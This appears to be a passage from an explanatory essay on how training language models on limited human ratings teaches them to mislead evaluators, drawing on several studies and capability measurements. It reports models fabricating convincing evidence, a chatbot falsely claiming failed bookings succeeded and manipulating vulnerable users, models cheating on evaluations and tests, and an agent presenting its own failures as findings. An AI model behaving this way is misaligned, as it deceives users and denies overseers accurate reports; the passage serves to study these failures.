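The researchers recruited 35 experienced readers for the first task and gave them three minutes per answer, far too little to read the passage properly. For the second, 10 students with programming experience had 10 minutes per program and could write their own tests. The researchers trained the question-answering model with either a reward model built from judgments of similar arguments or a general one built from Chatbot Arena votes. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem,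 because the students mostly checked programs with a few simple tests.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific | 6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, general | 9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

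Evaluators approved more of the outputs after the models were trained, but the outputs were barely more correct. In the first row, the evaluators did worse than chance after training. The students who evaluated programs spent slightly longer on each one after training and wrote slightly more tests, so they weren't putting in less effort. The trained models invented more convincing evidence, argued more consistently for wrong answers and wrote programs that were harder to read. Some incorrect programs passed every test the students wrote.

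As a control, Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead. The models then improved at the tasks and misled people far less often when their answers were wrong, so the harm came from the flawed reward and not from reinforcement learning itself. But the evaluators were wrong on more than 40 per cent of the questions even before training, so the task was already too hard for them to judge reliably in three minutes. The study didn't vary the time limit, and more time might have reduced the effect.

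One warning method used a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. The probe had detected almost perfectly when another model was producing deliberately planted bad code, but on these models it did little better than chance at identifying wrong outputs.

### Learning from users who can't see what went wrong

Paid evaluators try to find the right answer, while users mostly report whether they are satisfied, often before they know how things turned out. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users.

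In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot admitted the problem. After a few rounds of training, it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, act as if it hadn't tried yet, or talk the user out of travelling.

The researchers then simulated users asking for advice about personal problems, and made only 2 per cent of them easy to exploit. The model learned to recognise these users and encourage their harmful wishes, while treating everyone else appropriately. Average results therefore give almost no warning of the problem. A tester who read 50 random conversations would have a 36 per cent chance of seeing none with an exploitable user. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity also often showed no deterioration.

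Real users may behave differently from simulated ones. The researchers admit that some of their settings were unrealistic, but they argue that a few real users who behave like the simulated ones would be enough. Paid raters should be harder to target individually because the model usually knows nothing about them, though it can still learn tricks that work on most people.

### How long the tasks are now, and who can grade them

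The models in the two 2024 studies had at most 27 billion parameters and were far weaker than the agents of 2026, so the studies' error rates are a poor guide to current systems. A stronger model could mislead raters less often because more of its work is right, or more often because its mistakes are harder to spot.

The tasks have become longer. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a human expert. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes about half the time. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported a horizon on software tasks of about 5 hours for Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. By November, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), models such as GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person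 about a working week, and that length was doubling every 3.6 months.

That pace would multiply task length by ten in a year. If people spent the same time checking each task, the share of the work they could check would fall to a tenth of what it was. An agent still fails half the time on tasks as long as its time horizon, so someone has to find out which of these weeks-long tasks it did well.

These figures are getting less certain as the tasks get longer. Cotra notes that researchers have often guessed how long the longest tasks would take a person instead of measuring it. The 95 per cent confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that having two experts attempt each of fifty new 32-hour tasks would take over 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues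 (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, conclude that the capabilities they track are becoming harder to measure. Measurement is also harder when models cheat. METR (2026) found that its result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated the model's attempts to do so.

Researchers also measure time horizons mainly on tasks with checkable results. To test models on work that needs an expert's judgment, the research organisation Epoch AI gave them its own staff's tasks, such as planning research and designing graphics. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, graded the results against the standards they apply to employees. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the requirements on average, and Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work.

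GPT-6 Astra made one of the mistakes in a pilot experiment on other models. It set their token budget so low that 22 per cent of runs couldn't return an answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about what the models could do. A rater who saw only the conclusion, and not the work behind it, might well have believed it.

Epoch repeated the test in November with newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models met the employee standard, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the highest scores on Epoch's index of benchmark results. A model can therefore lead the benchmarks and still produce work that an expert would not accept.

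So experts can still find serious faults in the best models' work, at least when they grade in their own field against a detailed standard. But the Epoch researchers say this takes more work than most standard benchmarks, and nobody can tell from a score how many faults the graders missed. Training a reward model would take thousands of such judgments.

### Rating after the consequences

If ratings come too early, developers can delay them. Waiting for real consequences may be slow or dangerous, so *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) simulates them. In the main test, a chatbot knows the features and prices of three products, while the customer has to ask about them. After the customer decides, a language model simulates the outcome, such as the delivery of a television without the 8K resolution the customer required. The rater judges the chatbot only after this simulation.

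The simulator doesn't need access to what the chatbot told the customer. A false claim about the television can persuade the customer to buy it, but it can't improve the simulated result. Even an inaccurate simulator therefore doesn't reward the chatbot for raising false hopes.

A language model supplied the ratings for training, but the researchers tested the finished chatbots on 200 people. True utility ranges from −1, for a purchase without the required feature, to 1, for the cheapest product that has it.

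| Ratings used in training | Satisfaction after the chat (out of 5) | Satisfaction after the outcome | True utility | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| After simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

Customers couldn't tell the difference at the end of the chat. A developer who measured only immediate satisfaction would have slightly preferred the chatbot that left people worse off than if they had bought nothing. A gap between immediate and later ratings is therefore a warning sign, and a developer can check for it on a small sample before training on immediate ratings.

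It is less clear whether the method works for long projects. Whether a television has 8K resolution is a simple fact, but the effects of a new billing system unfold over months. Liang and colleagues say that complex, multi-stage tasks will need more adaptive simulations. In the example of policies A and B, A has 20 visible failures, while B has 5 visible and 25 hidden ones, so a simulation has to reveal more than 60 per cent of the hidden failures before A looks better. A simulation that covers only the first week may not reveal that many.

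### Allowing for what the rater believed

Developers could also keep the same ratings and change the model of the human evaluators. In the robot-hand experiment, if that model included the evaluators' false belief that the hand was holding the ball, the learner could attribute their approval to grasping rather than to hovering in front of the ball.

Lang and colleagues tried this on four versions of their software examples, with simulated raters whose beliefs the learner knew exactly. Ordinary RLHF failed in all four, while the corrected method found the best policy in three. They attribute one of those successes to luck, because the feedback also fit a reward that would have led to bad behaviour.

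A rater can't give different feedback on events that look the same to her. Suppose a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, and the rater thinks the two equally likely. A learner can then infer only their average value from her feedback. If each is worth 5, the learner could conclude that suppressing errors is worth 100 and not suppressing them is worth −90, because those values also average 5. An agent trained on those values would always suppress errors, even though the learner's model of the rater was perfect.

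Nobody can list a real person's beliefs about every possible sequence of events. Lang and Forré therefore describe beliefs in terms of features, such as whether the program works and whether the log is honest. In their model,

true value = the sum of (worth of each feature × how far it is present)

rating = the sum of (worth of each feature × how far the rater believes it is present).

Given the raters' beliefs about each example, the learner can infer how much they value each feature, as long as those beliefs vary enough between examples. For instance, some raters may mistakenly believe that a program works but its log is dishonest, while others mistakenly believe that it fails but its log is honest. The learner can then infer how much working programs and honest logs each matter to them. It can't separate the two if raters always believe that working programs have honest logs and failing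 ones have dishonest logs.

The learner can do without the rater's exact list of features if it has a richer list that can represent every reward and every pattern of feedback the true list allows, and if the rater's beliefs still vary enough to determine the reward. Lang and Forré suggest building such a list from the internal representations of a large AI model. The proposal is theoretical, and they leave experiments to future work. It also assumes that raters are wrong only about what happened, not about what they want.

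### Letting programs and models check the work

Developers may not need a rater when a program can test the result. In the control experiment by Wen and colleagues, for example, rewarding true correctness improved the models and made them less misleading. But this depends heavily on the tests. In the same study, rewarding models for passing only the two simplest tests produced programs that fooled people. A capable model may also attack the test system itself, as the coding agents in the previous section did.

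Checkable rewards have probably helped some abilities advance faster than others. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where programs can easily verify answers, and warns that other tasks may not have sped up as much. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations, a task that programs can't easily check, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models have the most to learn in work like this, which still needs human judgment.

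Other AI models could help people judge such work, for example by criticising an answer, writing tests, breaking a long task into parts or debating each other. Wen and colleagues noted in 2024 that researchers had rarely tried such methods on subtle errors that mislead people. Today's models may not be reliable at this. According to Newsroom America, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments in METR's tests. The Epoch researchers also found that models did worse on open-ended tasks, including those that involve judgment, than on clearly defined ones.

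Using an AI judge also changes which harmful behaviour a model learns. Williams and colleagues used a second language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking task, this made the chatbot stop lying about failed bookings but learn to steer people away from booking, which the judge was less likely to catch. Mixing in ordinary safety training improved the model's scores on safety tests but reduced the harmful behaviour only slightly.

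A more dependable check is to have experts fully inspect a random sample of jobs. If they inspected 200 jobs from each of policies A and B, they would find around 40 failures by A and 60 by B, with about a 99 per cent chance of finding more by B. But if each job takes an expert a week to inspect, 400 inspections would take one person about eight years. Developers can do this for a few important comparisons, but not for every step of training.

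### Separating length from everything else

The evidence doesn't yet establish how much of the harm comes from length itself. Wen and colleagues studied answers that people had to judge in minutes, and Liang and colleagues studied short shopping conversations. Williams and colleagues came closest to testing length when they trained over as many as 10 steps instead of one or two. They saw no significant increase in harmful behaviour, but the longer training was unstable, so their optimiser may have been too weak to find the more harmful strategies.

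A better test would vary the number of steps and keep everything else the same, including the rater's chance of misjudging a single step. Researchers could join small tasks with known answers into jobs of 1, 10 and 100 parts and train a model on people's ratings of whole jobs. They could give some raters a fixed time per job and others a fixed time per part. If approval matched correctness less closely on longer jobs only when the time per job was fixed, the main problem would be work that raters didn't have time to check, and more rating time would help. If this happened in both groups, accumulated errors would be a more likely cause. To measure the effect of delay, the researchers could let half of each group see the results before rating.
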